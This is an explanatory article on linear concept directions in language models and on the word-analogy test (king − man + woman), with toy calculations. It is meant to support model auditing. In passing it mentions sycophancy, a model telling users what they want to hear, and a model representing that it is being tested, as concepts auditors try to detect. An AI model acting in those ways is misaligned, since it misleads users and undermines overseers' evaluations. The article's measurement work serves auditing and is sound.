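# How reliable are linear concept directions as instruments for auditing language models?

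## What is a concept direction, and what does it mean to measure with one?

Language models compute with lists of numbers. A concept direction is a vector in the space of these numbers along which researchers believe a named concept varies, such as gender, truth or the difference between English and French. If the concept does line up with that direction, a person can score how strongly it is present while the model processes a text, and can strengthen or weaken it by adding or subtracting the vector. Both uses interest auditors, who examine models to support claims about their properties or hidden behaviour.

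### Vectors, layers and offsets

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word or a text. Older systems gave every word one fixed embedding. Current language models also start by looking up a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), but they then pass these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises every vector based on the tokens before it. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers (Nadaf, 2026, *Steerable but Not Decodable*). A ten-token sentence therefore produces 320 hidden states, and finding a direction for a concept requires choosing which layer and token to take it from.

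We can compare vectors using their dot product or their cosine similarity. The dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results, so (3, 0) · (4, 1) = 3 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 12. It depends on both how closely the vectors' directions match and how long they are. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by both lengths, here 12 / (3 × √17), or about 0.97. It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). In a space of 4,096 dimensions, unlike on flat paper, two directions picked uniformly at random nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Even a cosine of 0.2 is therefore far larger than we would expect from such a random pair.

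An offset is the difference between the vectors of two related words, such as woman − man. If queen − king is roughly the same offset, then king − man + woman should be near "queen". The analogy test checks whether "queen" is the nearest word. A concept direction extends this idea from one pair of words to many examples, which may be whole sentences.

### Two ways to estimate a direction

The simpler method is the difference in means. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, applied it to plain statements such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", some true and some false. They ran the statements through Meta's LLaMA-2 models, recorded a hidden state near the end of each statement, and subtracted the average hidden state for the false statements from the average for the true ones.

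Suppose a model's hidden states have only two numbers. Two texts with the concept give (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two without it give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 2), so the difference in means is (3, 0). Its second number is 0 because both groups have the same average there. The midpoint between the averages is (2.5, 2), so the cut-off is 2.5 on the first number. If a new text has the hidden state (4, 1), the concept counts as present because 4 is above 2.5.

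The score a text gets from such a projection is called its reading. If we take the dot product with (3, 0), the new text's reading is 12 and the cut-off is 7.5. If we first scale the direction to length 1, they are 4 and 2.5, so the units are arbitrary. The zero point is arbitrary too. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses a difference in means to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences and puts the boundary at a reading of zero, which works when the midpoint between the groups has a reading near zero. On the four raw points above, that boundary would classify every point as having the concept.

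The other usual method is the linear probe, a linear classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict whether a concept is present. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced it in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to test how well a linear classifier can separate classes at each layer of a network. A probe has a list of weights w, which serves as the concept direction, and a constant b. Training adjusts both so that w · h + b is positive for hidden states h with the concept and negative for the rest.

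The two methods can disagree, even on clean data. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which the direction for truth is not at right angles to the direction for some unrelated feature. Logistic regression, the most common way to fit a probe, then tilts its weights away from the unrelated feature to separate the examples better. The difference in means does not tilt, as long as that feature varies independently of truth. Such a tilt is easy to compute by hand with linear discriminant analysis, an older classifier that corrects the difference in means for the spread within each group. For the four points above, it gives a direction proportional to (2, −1).

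| Hidden state | Status | Reading along (3, 0) | Reading along (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | concept present | 9 | 5 |
| (5, 3) | concept present | 15 | 7 |
| (1, 1) | concept absent | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 3) | concept absent | 3 | −1 |
| (2.5, 2) | midpoint, the cut-off | 7.5 | 3 |
| (4, 1) | new text | 12 | 7 |
| (3, 4) | another new text | 9 | 2 |

Both directions separate the four labelled points perfectly, and their cosine is about 0.89, but they classify (3, 4) differently. The labelled data can't show which classification is right. On real true/false statements, *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports the highest accuracies for logistic regression and a related linear classifier, and reasonable accuracies for the difference in means. Marks and Tegmark found the methods about equally accurate, but found that changing hidden states along the difference in means affected the model's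 output more.

The AUROC is a common measure of how well readings sort texts. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so chance gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Along (3, 0), the positives score 9 and 15 and the negatives both score 3, so all four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 1. If we add a negative that scores 12, five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC falls to 0.83. Because the AUROC depends only on order, it does not show where to put the cut-off or whether a cut-off that works for one collection of texts will work for another.

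### Three meanings of "linear representation"

All of this assumes that the concept lines up with a direction. Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis, and many now build on it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They also complain that much of this literature uses the hypothesis to justify its methods instead of testing it, and that the usual version ("some features are directions") is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it.

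The phrase covers several claims, and Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) separate three of them in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. In the subspace sense, the offsets from "man" to "woman", from "king" to "queen" and for all similar pairs lie along one line, which represents the concept. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can read the concept's value. For example, a weighted sum of the hidden state's components gives the log-odds that the output will be in French rather than English. In the intervention sense, adding a suitable vector changes the concept's value and leaves other concepts alone. Park and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 the words "Long live the", for which its most likely next word was "king". As they added more of a male-to-female vector, "queen" became the most likely, and at the largest strength they show, "king" had dropped out of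 the top five.

The three senses look almost the same when written as formulas. Lee and colleagues point out that if v is the direction, adding α times v to a hidden state must raise the reading along v by α times the squared length of v. In the toy model, adding (3, 0) to the negative example (1, 1) produces (4, 1), and the reading rises from 3 to 12. This increase follows from arithmetic alone, and adding a random vector would also raise the reading along that vector. But researchers have to test experimentally whether the model's *output* changes in the way the concept's name suggests.

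Park and colleagues prove a connection between the senses, using a way of measuring angles that they call the causal inner product. Their proofs concern the last step of the model, where the final hidden state turns into probabilities for the next word. Most auditing work uses earlier layers, where the theorem does not apply. Lee and colleagues find that studies report the clearest linear structure in those earlier layers.

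So an auditor needs separate evidence for each sense. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted, which Lee and colleagues call representation *formation*, but not that later layers rely on it, which they call *use*. Sometimes it does not even show that training put the information there. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated data with two underlying quantities and fed the data through a network with random, untrained weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly, because with enough random features, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth quantity. An abstract concept in text may be harder to recover than two smooth quantities, but the result does mean that auditors need to compare a probe's accuracy with that of a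 probe fitted to an untrained network.

Steering, which means adding a concept direction to a model's hidden states to change its output, can also succeed where a reading fails. Nadaf steered six models on 12 small tasks, such as giving the plural or the opposite of a word. In ten of the 72 combinations of model and task, steering worked although the logit lens, a tool that applies the model's own output step to earlier layers, could not find the correct answer at any layer. A small nonlinear classifier could find it in five of those ten. In three other combinations, the logit lens found the answer but steering failed. The logit lens is not trained on the task, so a probe fitted to labelled answers might have done better, and the ten cases do not prove that linear reading was impossible. They do show that successful steering is not proof that the logit lens can read the answer. Yao, Li and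 Liu (2026) give a geometrical reason for caution too. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, they argue that offsets and probe weights are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers.

### Reliability and validity

Using a direction to read a concept is a kind of measurement, so we can ask how reliable and how valid it is. Reliability is the extent to which a measurement comes out the same when someone repeats it under conditions that should not matter. A bathroom scale that shows 70, 64 and 75 kilograms for the same person within a minute is unreliable. Validity is the extent to which a measurement reflects the concept it is named for. A scale that shows 73 kilograms every time for someone who weighs 70 is reliable but wrong, which is a failure of validity. Using a scale to measure fitness would be a worse failure,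 because even a perfectly accurate scale measures fitness poorly. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of using language models as judges, classifies random error under reliability and systematic error under validity.

Poor reliability also limits how much validity anyone can demonstrate. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on psychological research with language models, gives the standard result that a measure's observed correlation with any outside criterion cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.40 can therefore correlate with such a criterion at 0.63 at most.

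Repeating a measurement with a concept direction is informative only if something that should not matter is changed, because running the same text through the same model returns the same hidden state apart from rounding. An auditor can estimate the direction separately from each half of the examples and take the cosine between the two results (split-half agreement), or paraphrase the texts and measure them again. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) includes a retest or a rigorous paraphrase check in its checklist for social measures built on embeddings, and gives only partial credit for stability on a small or unrepresentative subset.

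Validity is harder to check because there is often nothing independent to check against. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) contrasts this with temperature, which has a definition that does not depend on any particular thermometer. A direction for "deception" has no such independent definition. It measures whatever separated the texts that people labelled deceptive from those they labelled honest. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) warns that a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, should not merely measure politeness. If every sycophantic example in a dataset is more polite than every non-sycophantic one, a direction that measures only politeness will have an AUROC of 1 on that dataset.

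### What an auditor wants from a reading

The least demanding use of a concept direction is detection, which means judging whether a given text involves the concept in a given model. The auditor needs a direction that separates positives from negatives, a cut-off, and an estimate of the error rate on similar texts. Even a direction that tracks something correlated with the concept may be enough, as long as the correlation holds. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linear representation has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. A detector can stay within that limit if it is used only in the stated setting.

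Two models can give different readings even when they behave identically. A copy of the toy model that doubles every hidden state and halves it again before the next step would produce the same outputs, but its difference in means would be (6, 0), its hidden state for the new text would be (8, 2), and the reading would be 48 instead of 12. Measuring from the midpoint and dividing by the squared length of the direction gives 0.5 for both models. That corrects for scale, but real models also differ in their coordinates and layers, and their "sycophancy" directions may respond to different things. Psychometricians call the missing property measurement invariance, which means that a test works the same way in everything it compares.

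A claim of absence, such as "this model does not represent that it is being tested", is the hardest to support. A low reading fits that claim, but it fits equally well if the concept sits in another layer or if the model holds it in a form that no single direction captures. Some models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The auditor may also have defined the concept in the wrong terms. Lee and colleagues describe how researchers trained linear probes on a small model of the board game Othello to tell white pieces from black, and got only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. The researchers might have concluded that the model had no linear record of the board. But when they relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy reached 99 per cent. To support a claim of absence, an auditor has to show that the instrument would have detected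 the concept in whatever form the model might hold it.

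## Is queen the nearest neighbour of king − man + woman?

Queen is the nearest neighbour in the standard version of the test, which excludes "king", "man" and "woman" as possible answers. Without that exclusion, the nearest word to a sum of this kind is almost always one of the input words, usually the one in the position of "king". Anyone who wants to treat the offset "woman − man" as a concept direction therefore needs to know how much of the test's success comes from the offset and how much from the exclusion.

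### From an equation to a benchmark

The queen example comes from an earlier paper by Tomas Mikolov and two co-authors. Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013) built a large benchmark around the same arithmetic in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. They trained embeddings on about six billion tokens of Google News text. One of their two training methods, skip-gram, adjusts each word's vector to help predict nearby words, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

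Each question gives a pair a : a* and a third word b, and the task is to find the fourth word, b*. In "man is to woman as king is to what?", a is "man", a* is "woman", b is "king" and b* is "queen". A program first computes the landing point b + (a* − a). It then takes the cosine between this point and every word in the vocabulary, strikes a, a* and b from the ranking, and returns the word at the top. As a formula, the answer is

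x* = argmax cos(x, b + a* − a), over every word x except a, a* and b,

where "argmax" means the x that gives the highest value. Striking out the three input words is the exclusion rule, which Mikolov and colleagues mention only in a parenthesis. They counted an answer as right only if it was exactly b*, so even a synonym was a mistake.

Mikolov and colleagues wrote the questions by listing word pairs by hand and combining the pairs within each list. A list of 68 large American cities and their states yielded about 2,500 questions. The full set has 19,544 questions on 14 relations, and their best embeddings answered 65.6 per cent of them correctly. Random guessing would almost never find the right word in so large a vocabulary, so the vectors clearly contain something useful. They also found that averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using one, raised accuracy by about ten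 points. Averaging cancels some of what is peculiar to each example, and a difference in means relies on the same effect.

### How the test can pass for the wrong reason

A made-up five-word vocabulary shows what the exclusion rule can hide. The vector for king is (5, 1) and the offset woman − man is (0, 1), so king − man + woman is (5, 1) + (0, 1) = (5, 2).

| Word | Vector | Cosine with landing point (5, 2) | Cosine with "king" alone | Cosine with opposite landing point (5, 0) |
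|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (5, 1) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| queen | (5, −1) | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| man | (1, 4) | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| woman | (1, 5) | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| cabbage | (−3, 2) | −0.57 | −0.71 | −0.83 |

The word nearest to the landing point is "king". The rule excludes it, which leaves "queen" as the nearest remaining word, so the test counts as passed. But queen − king is (0, −2), the exact opposite direction to woman − man. The offset contributed nothing to this result, because "queen" is the only other word near "king". Looking up the nearest neighbour of "king", or subtracting the offset instead of adding it, would have given the same answer.

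### Linzen's controls

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, checked how far this happens with real embeddings, using the 14 relations from Mikolov's benchmark. Five involve cities and countries: common capitals (506 questions), all capitals (4,524), US cities and their states (2,467), currencies (866) and nationalities (1,599). One is gender, as in boy : girl (506). The other eight are grammatical. One forms plural nouns (1,332). Three change a verb's form, from base to gerund (1,056), gerund to past tense (1,560) or base to third person (870). Four change an adjective into an adverb (992), a comparative (1,332), a superlative (1,122) or a form with the prefix "un-" (812).

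Linzen ran the questions on three sets of embeddings, or spaces. He trained all three on the same web text and Wikipedia articles, using the skip-gram method in word2vec, the software that Mikolov's group released. They differed only in whether training used two, five or ten words of context on each side. In each space he compared the standard test with several variants.

| Variant | What the program looks for | Input words excluded? |
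|---|---|---|
| Literal test | the word nearest to b + a* − a | no |
| Standard test | the word nearest to b + a* − a | yes |
| b alone | the word nearest to b | yes |
| Without a | the word nearest to b + a* | yes |
| Opposite offset | the word nearest to b − (a* − a) | yes |
| Multiplicative | the highest cos(x, b) × cos(x, a*) / cos(x, a) | yes |
| Reversed | b, given a* : a and b* | yes |

The literal test failed almost completely. In the five-word space, the nearest word to the landing point was b in 93 per cent of cases and a* in another 5 per cent, which leaves about 2 per cent for every other word in the vocabulary. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, repeated the literal test with another kind of embedding, GloVe, and a broader benchmark of 40 relations. Again b was the most common result. They infer that the offset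 is typically too small to move the landing point away from b and towards a different word. (The next section gives the algebra.)

Searching near b alone, without adding the offset, found the right plural 70 per cent of the time. "Banana" and "bananas" appear in much the same sentences, so their vectors are close together and the offset between them is short. Adding that offset to the vector for another singular noun changes little, and if the noun's plural is already the nearest word, the test will find it whether or not the two pairs have similar offsets. If success depended on the offset, reversing its direction should make the test fail, but the reversed offset still found the right plural 45 per cent of the time.

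The variant that omits a tests whether the subtraction matters. Its correct answers may just be words that resemble both remaining inputs. In "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?", for example, a word close to both "Greece" and "Oslo" is quite likely to be "Norway", and a program can find it without using "Athens". This variant did better than b alone in ten of the 14 categories.

Reversal keeps the same word pairs and flips the sign of the offset. The question "Chicago is to Illinois as Sacramento is to what?" becomes "Illinois is to Chicago as California is to what?" Accuracy fell in most categories when the questions were reversed, by 11 points on average, although both directions would be equally hard if the test measured only how consistent the offsets are. For US cities it fell from 69 to 17 per cent. That category is an unfair example because several cities belong to the same state,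 so the offsets can't all be identical, and a reversed question has several sensible answers, of which the scoring accepts one. Common capitals avoid this problem, since each country in a pair has one capital, but accuracy there still fell from 90 to 53 per cent.

Crowding may explain why reversing an analogy changes accuracy. A word's nearest neighbour can have closer neighbours of its own, just as the house nearest to an isolated farm may stand in a village. Linzen also reversed the analogies for a search that uses only the words near b, and compared the changes in accuracy across categories. Where this search lost accuracy, the offset method tended to lose accuracy too, with a correlation of 0.72. Much of the offset method's response to reversal could therefore be predicted without using the offset.

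### The same score from different spaces

The standard test's accuracy ranged from 13 to 90 per cent across categories in the five-word space. Currencies and adverbs did badly, while capitals and comparatives did well, so grammar and knowledge of the world each had strong and weak categories. An overall score hides this variation and depends on how many questions each category has. The "all capitals" category has almost nine times as many questions as gender.

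The baselines also change which space looks best. Linzen reports the overall accuracy of the standard test and its margin over two of the baselines. Subtracting the margins gives the baselines' own scores:

| Words of context on each side | Standard test | b alone | Without a | Standard test's lead over b alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 11% | 12% | 42 points |
| 5 | 60% | 24% | 31% | 36 points |
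| 10 | 58% | 25% | 32% | 33 points |

The two-word space gives the most evidence that the offset matters, although it has the lowest raw score and the five-word space has the highest. The ten-word space scores five points higher than the two-word space, but a search near b alone accounts for 25 of its 58 points. The raw ranking also depends on the relation. On third-person verbs, the two-word space scored 70 per cent and the ten-word space 44, while on US cities they scored 42 and 68.

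So besides the comparison with an untrained network, an auditor needs to know how many of the right texts a method would have found without using the concept direction.

### Changing the scoring rule

The multiplicative variant comes from Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*. They first rewrote the standard test. If every word vector has length 1, ranking words by their cosine with b + a* − a gives the same order as ranking them by

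cos(x, b) + cos(x, a*) − cos(x, a).

This works because the dot product distributes over the sum, and the length of b − a + a* is the same for every candidate. The test therefore searches for a word that resembles b and a* but not a. This can be described entirely as adding and subtracting ordinary similarities between words, without the idea of moving along a direction.

In a sum, one large similarity can also outweigh the others. Levy and Goldberg give the example "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", using vectors built from counts of how often each word appears near others. "Iraq" scores 0.206 for its similarity to "Baghdad", plus 0.049 for "England", minus 0.038 for "London", a total of 0.217. "Mosul", another Iraqi city, scores higher, at 0.244 + 0.031 − 0.031 = 0.244. "Iraq" is more similar to "England" than "Mosul" is, since both are countries, but that difference is tiny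 compared with the two words' similarities to "Baghdad".

Their remedy was to multiply and divide:

cos(x, b) × cos(x, a*) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001).

The small constant prevents division by zero. The score now depends on ratios instead of absolute differences, and "Iraq" scores higher, 0.259 to 0.236. Cosines between embeddings can be negative, so Levy and Goldberg first rescale them to run from 0 to 1. On Mikolov's questions, the change raised the accuracy of their embeddings from 62.7 to 66.7 per cent and that of the count-based vectors from 45.1 to 68.2 per cent. Linzen found a smaller average gain of three points.

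The count-based vectors had not changed, so the extra 23 points came entirely from the scoring rule. An analogy score therefore depends on both the vectors and the rule used to search them. The multiplicative rule also never computes the point king − man + woman, so a high score under it is even weaker evidence that the relation is a constant offset.

Levy and Goldberg also tried a rule that depends only on direction. It chooses the word x for which the direction of x − b is closest to that of a* − a, however far x is from b. With embeddings, its accuracy on Mikolov's questions was 14.5 per cent. This is weaker evidence against parallel offsets than it may seem, because the vocabulary had nearly 190,000 words, and many unrelated words may lie in roughly the right direction from b. For "king", the rule is likely to find something female that is not royal. On a different benchmark, where the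 program only had to rank a short list of related word pairs, direction alone did better than the standard rule, by 44.8 to 38.5 per cent. Direction seems to carry information about the relation, but success in an open search also depends heavily on closeness to b.

Neighbourhoods can produce wrong answers too. On questions about cities and states, Levy and Goldberg's embeddings returned "Fresno" as a wrong answer 82 times. Levy and Goldberg called an error a default when the same wrong word came up at least ten times for one relation, and defaults made up 39 per cent of the embeddings' mistakes.

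### What survives the controls

People solving analogies also rule out the words in the question, so they don't answer "king" when asked what "king" becomes. Linzen accepts this in a footnote, but he argues that building the rule into a program makes its success weaker evidence about how the vectors are arranged. I think the rule is sensible in a program meant to solve analogies, but when the test is used to study the vectors, the rule removes the main sign that adding the offset has not moved b as far as b*.

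The rule also excludes only three words, so "queen" must still rank above the rest of the vocabulary. The baselines are much worse at finding such answers. In Linzen's results, the offset method beat every baseline in every category, though sometimes by a small margin.

A larger study supports this partial defence. Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov (2017), in *What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality*, pooled 152,251 questions from 147 categories. They scored each question 1 if the right word came first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, rather than counting only exact hits. They compared the offset method with a generous baseline that used the right answer's rank among the neighbours of a* or of b, whichever was better. On Mikolov's plurals, the offset method averaged 0.841 and the baseline 0.711, so most of the success again came from the answer's closeness to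 a* or b. On his gender questions the gap was much wider, 0.933 against 0.618.

Grammatical endings and names of places and people also showed clear gains over the baseline. For relations between ordinary words, such as opposites or parts and wholes, the average gain was about zero, with gender as the one clear exception. The queen example is therefore a poor guide to relations in general, because it uses gender, where the offset does help. These results come from older, fixed embeddings, so the hidden states of language models need separate tests.

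The exclusion rule can lower a score as well as raise it. Rogers and colleagues give the example "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", where the right answer is "white" but the rule excludes it because it appears in the question. Questions about colours, languages and the names of young animals all have this problem. It matters even more in audits for bias, where the unbiased answer may be a word already in the question.

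Rogers and colleagues also show that the answer can depend on which example pair supplies the offset. They tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" using the offset between a verb and its "re-" form, taken from ten different pairs in turn. Only one of the ten, apply : reapply, led to "remarry". Acquire : reacquire led to "fiancée", engage : reengage to "eloped", and three other pairs to "marrying". If the relation had one constant offset, the choice of pair should not matter. However, this is a single hand-picked word, so it doesn't tell us how often the choice does matter.

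The offsets may still be regular, because a nearest-neighbour search tests for this only indirectly. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, agree that the standard test is flawed, but they find regularities in several popular embeddings when they measure the offsets themselves.

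## Are the offsets of one relation parallel and equally long?

The offsets of one relation have similar lengths but are far from parallel. Even for plurals and verb endings, which are among the most regular relations in common word embeddings, two offsets have an average cosine of about 0.3, which corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. They are still more parallel than offsets between mismatched words, so the embeddings contain some information about the relation.

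In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013), the paper with the queen example, Mikolov and his two co-authors made the original claim that each relation has its own specific offset. If that were exactly true, a relation's offsets would all match in both direction and length. The subspace sense of "linear representation" is weaker because it only requires the offsets to lie along one line.

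Length can matter even when offsets are parallel, though. *All or None* (2024), a theoretical paper, studies the vectors that a language model uses to score possible next tokens. It treats two offsets between these vectors as parallel if one is a multiple of the other, which corresponds to proportional log-odds within the two word pairs. Suppose the offset from "lucky" to "luckiest" points the same way as the one from "easy" to "easiest" but is twice as long. In a context where "easiest" is three times as likely as "easy", "luckiest" is nine times as likely as "lucky". If the offsets were equally long, both ratios would be three.

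### What goes into an analogy score

Write o_a for the offset a* − a and o_b for the offset b* − b. The analogy test scores b* by its cosine with the landing point b + o_a. If we leave aside the division by the vectors' lengths, this is the dot product (b + o_a) · b*. Fournier and colleagues replace b* with b + o_b in part of this expression and get three terms:

(b + o_a) · b* = b · b* + o_a · o_b + o_a · b

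The term b · b* is the within-pair similarity, or how close "king" and "queen" already are. The offset similarity, o_a · o_b, is what the test is supposed to measure. The last term, o_a · b, does not involve b*, so it adds the same amount to every candidate's score.

In the previous section's five-word vocabulary, "queen" gets 24 from within-pair similarity, −2 from offset similarity and 1 from the last term, for a total of 23. It passes the test even though offset similarity lowers its score.

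Fournier and colleagues calculated the three terms for the word2vec vectors that Mikolov's group trained on Google News. They used the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. Ten relations are inflectional (student : students), ten derivational (bake : baker), ten encyclopaedic (Athens : Greece) and ten lexicographic, such as synonyms (sofa : couch) and opposites (up : down). Within-pair similarity was large compared with the other terms. The average offset similarity was positive for every relation, but almost always smaller than the within-pair similarity.

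Rogers and colleagues also found, by a different method, that accuracy depended on how close b and b* were. In nearly 40 per cent of the BATS questions that the standard test answered correctly, b and b* were within ten neighbours of each other. In over 40 per cent of the questions with low accuracy, they were more than 90 neighbours apart.

If gender is the main difference between "king" and "queen", their vectors should be alike in other respects, so high similarity within a pair is not a fault in itself. But a single score combines this similarity with how regular the offset is.

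### When the landing point is nearer to b* than to b

The literal test, which allows the input words as answers, usually returns b. A short derivation shows how parallel the offsets would have to be to prevent this. The landing point is b + o_a, so its distance from b is |o_a|, the length of the offset. Its distance from b* is |b + o_a − b*|, which equals |o_a − o_b|. So b* is nearer than b when

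|o_a − o_b|² < |o_a|²

|o_a|² − 2 o_a · o_b + |o_b|² < |o_a|²

|o_b|² < 2 o_a · o_b.

If both offsets have the same length, their dot product is that length squared times the cosine of the angle between them. The condition then requires a cosine above 0.5, which means an angle of less than 60 degrees. The table shows cases where o_b is (5, 0).

| o_a | Length of o_a | Cosine with o_b | Distance from landing point to b | Distance from landing point to b* | Nearer word |
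|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 5 | 0.80 | 5.0 | 3.2 | b* |
| (3, 4) | 5 | 0.60 | 5.0 | 4.5 | b* |
| (1.4, 4.8) | 5 | 0.28 | 5.0 | 6.0 | b |
| (2.8, 9.6) | 10 | 0.28 | 10.0 | 9.8 | b* |

The last row shows why length matters. Doubling the offset makes b* the nearer of the two words without improving the direction. But it also moves the landing point further from both words, so other words may well be nearer to it.

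The analogy test ranks words by cosine rather than distance, but the condition is the same for vectors of length 1. The vector b + o_a has a higher cosine with b* than with b when (b + o_a) · o_b is positive, or equivalently when o_a · o_b > −b · o_b. For unit vectors, −b · o_b equals 1 − b · b*, which is half of |o_b|², so the condition is again |o_b|² < 2 o_a · o_b.

Fournier and colleagues derive the cosine version of the condition, which requires the offset similarity to make up for the difference between b and b*. The Google News vectors do not all have length 1, but the lengths of b and b* were similar enough for the condition to apply approximately. On average, the offset similarity was too small to make up for the difference.

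Meeting the condition does not guarantee success, because the expected word b* must also be closer to the landing point than every other word in the vocabulary, including a*, which is |b − a| away.

### Are the offsets too short?

Rogers and colleagues blamed the literal test's failure on short offsets. Fournier and colleagues disagree, arguing that the offsets within a relation have similar lengths, so if o_b is long enough to lead from b to b*, o_a should be long enough too.

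They also calculated the terms of the score for the case where o_a exactly equals o_b. The within-pair and offset terms came out about the same size, which implies that the offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. This is not very surprising, because the offset between two vectors of length 1 has length √(2 − 2 cos(b, b*)). A pair with a cosine of 0.5 has an offset of length 1, and even a pair with a cosine of 0.9 has one of length 0.45.

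The landing point can be far from b and still have b as its nearest word. If you walk five kilometres north from a village, you are still closer to the village than to a town five kilometres east of it, which is now about seven kilometres away. An embedding space has hundreds of dimensions, and most directions lead away from b without leading towards any other word.

### How parallel the offsets are

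To compare directions without the effect of length, Fournier and colleagues scale each offset to length 1 and call the result o_i for the i-th word pair. Their offset concentration score (OCS) is the average cosine between the offsets of a relation with N pairs:

OCS = 1 / (N(N − 1)) × the sum of o_i · o_j over all i and j with i ≠ j.

A score of 1 means the offsets are perfectly parallel. In the Google News embeddings, the average score was 0.295 for inflectional, 0.198 for encyclopaedic, 0.156 for derivational and 0.031 for lexicographic relations.

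Fournier and colleagues also tested five other embeddings. GloVe, like word2vec, learns only from text, while dict2vec and Numberbatch also use other sources of knowledge about words. The figures for the language models BERT and GPT-2 use only the fixed vector that each model looks up for a token before its first layer. The table gives the results for inflectional relations, ordered by OCS.

| Embedding | OCS | Literal test | Standard test |
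|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.097 | 1.9% | 11.9% |
| dict2vec | 0.099 | 0.1% | 50.3% |
| BERT | 0.217 | 1.8% | 56.8% |
| word2vec | 0.295 | 9.9% | 68.6% |
| GloVe | 0.345 | 22.4% | 64.5% |
| Numberbatch | 0.357 | 22.6% | 36.0% |

The three embeddings with the most parallel offsets do best on the literal test, as expected from the derivation. The embeddings rank differently on the standard test, where Numberbatch, which has the most parallel offsets, comes second to last. Six embeddings are too few to establish a rule. Individual pairs also vary around the averages. Even where the average cosine is 0.36, some pairs must have offsets parallel enough for the literal test to succeed.

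A correct answer on the literal test does not always show that the offset works. On encyclopaedic relations, word2vec scored 20.3 per cent on the literal test and 19.8 per cent on the standard test. The literal test allows the input words as answers, which can raise the score only when one of them is correct, as when snow and sugar are both white.

A concept direction is usually an average over many examples, and the offsets align more closely with that average than with each other. Fournier and colleagues show that the average cosine between each offset and the mean direction of all N offsets is √(1/N + OCS × (N − 1)/N). For a relation with 50 pairs and an OCS of 0.295, this gives 0.56. Part of that value arises because the average includes the offset being compared with it. The formula would give 0.14 even if the OCS were zero.

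A new pair with the same average similarity to the rest would have a cosine of about 0.53 with the mean direction, just above the 0.5 threshold. This is 0.295 divided by 0.556, the length of the averaged offset, which is short because the individual offsets partly cancel. Without this division, which rescales the averaged offset to unit length, the value would fall below the threshold. The same calculation with the derivational score of 0.156 gives only 0.38. These figures are calculated from averages and are not experimental results, but they give auditors a reason to check a direction on examples that weren't used to estimate it.

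### How parallel is parallel enough?

Levy and Goldberg's direction-only rule answered 14.5 per cent of Mikolov's questions correctly, but only 9.3 per cent of a set of 8,000 purely grammatical questions. The standard rule got 54.0 per cent on the grammatical set. With count-based vectors, the direction-only rule scored below 1 per cent on both sets.

These scores show that an offset's direction is not enough to pick out one word from a large vocabulary. We still need a baseline to judge whether a cosine of 0.3 is higher than we would find between unrelated offsets.

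Random vectors would be too easy a baseline. Names of countries appear in similar texts and so do names of capitals, so each group may occupy its own region of the space. All offsets from countries to capitals would then point roughly from one region to the other, whichever capital we paired with which country. Consider four made-up vectors:

- France (0, 0)
- China (0, 1)
- Paris (10, 1)
- Beijing (10, 0)

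The correct offsets, Paris − France = (10, 1) and Beijing − China = (10, −1), are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.98. But if we swap the capitals, Beijing − France and Paris − China are both (10, 0), with a cosine of 1, so the wrong pairs are more parallel than the right ones. This space has a direction from countries to capitals, but it doesn't indicate which capital belongs to which country.

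Fournier and colleagues therefore compare the real pairs of each relation with shuffled ones. They keep the starting words in place, reassign the end words at random while avoiding true pairs, and calculate the cosines between the new offsets. They repeat this 50 times for each relation. The pairing consistency score (PCS) is

PCS = the average, over the 50 shuffled sets, of AUROC(cosines between true offsets, cosines between shuffled offsets).

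It is the probability that two true offsets are more parallel than two shuffled ones, so chance is 0.5. For the Google News embeddings, the results were:

| Type of relation | OCS, true pairs | OCS, shuffled pairs | PCS, true pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivational | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
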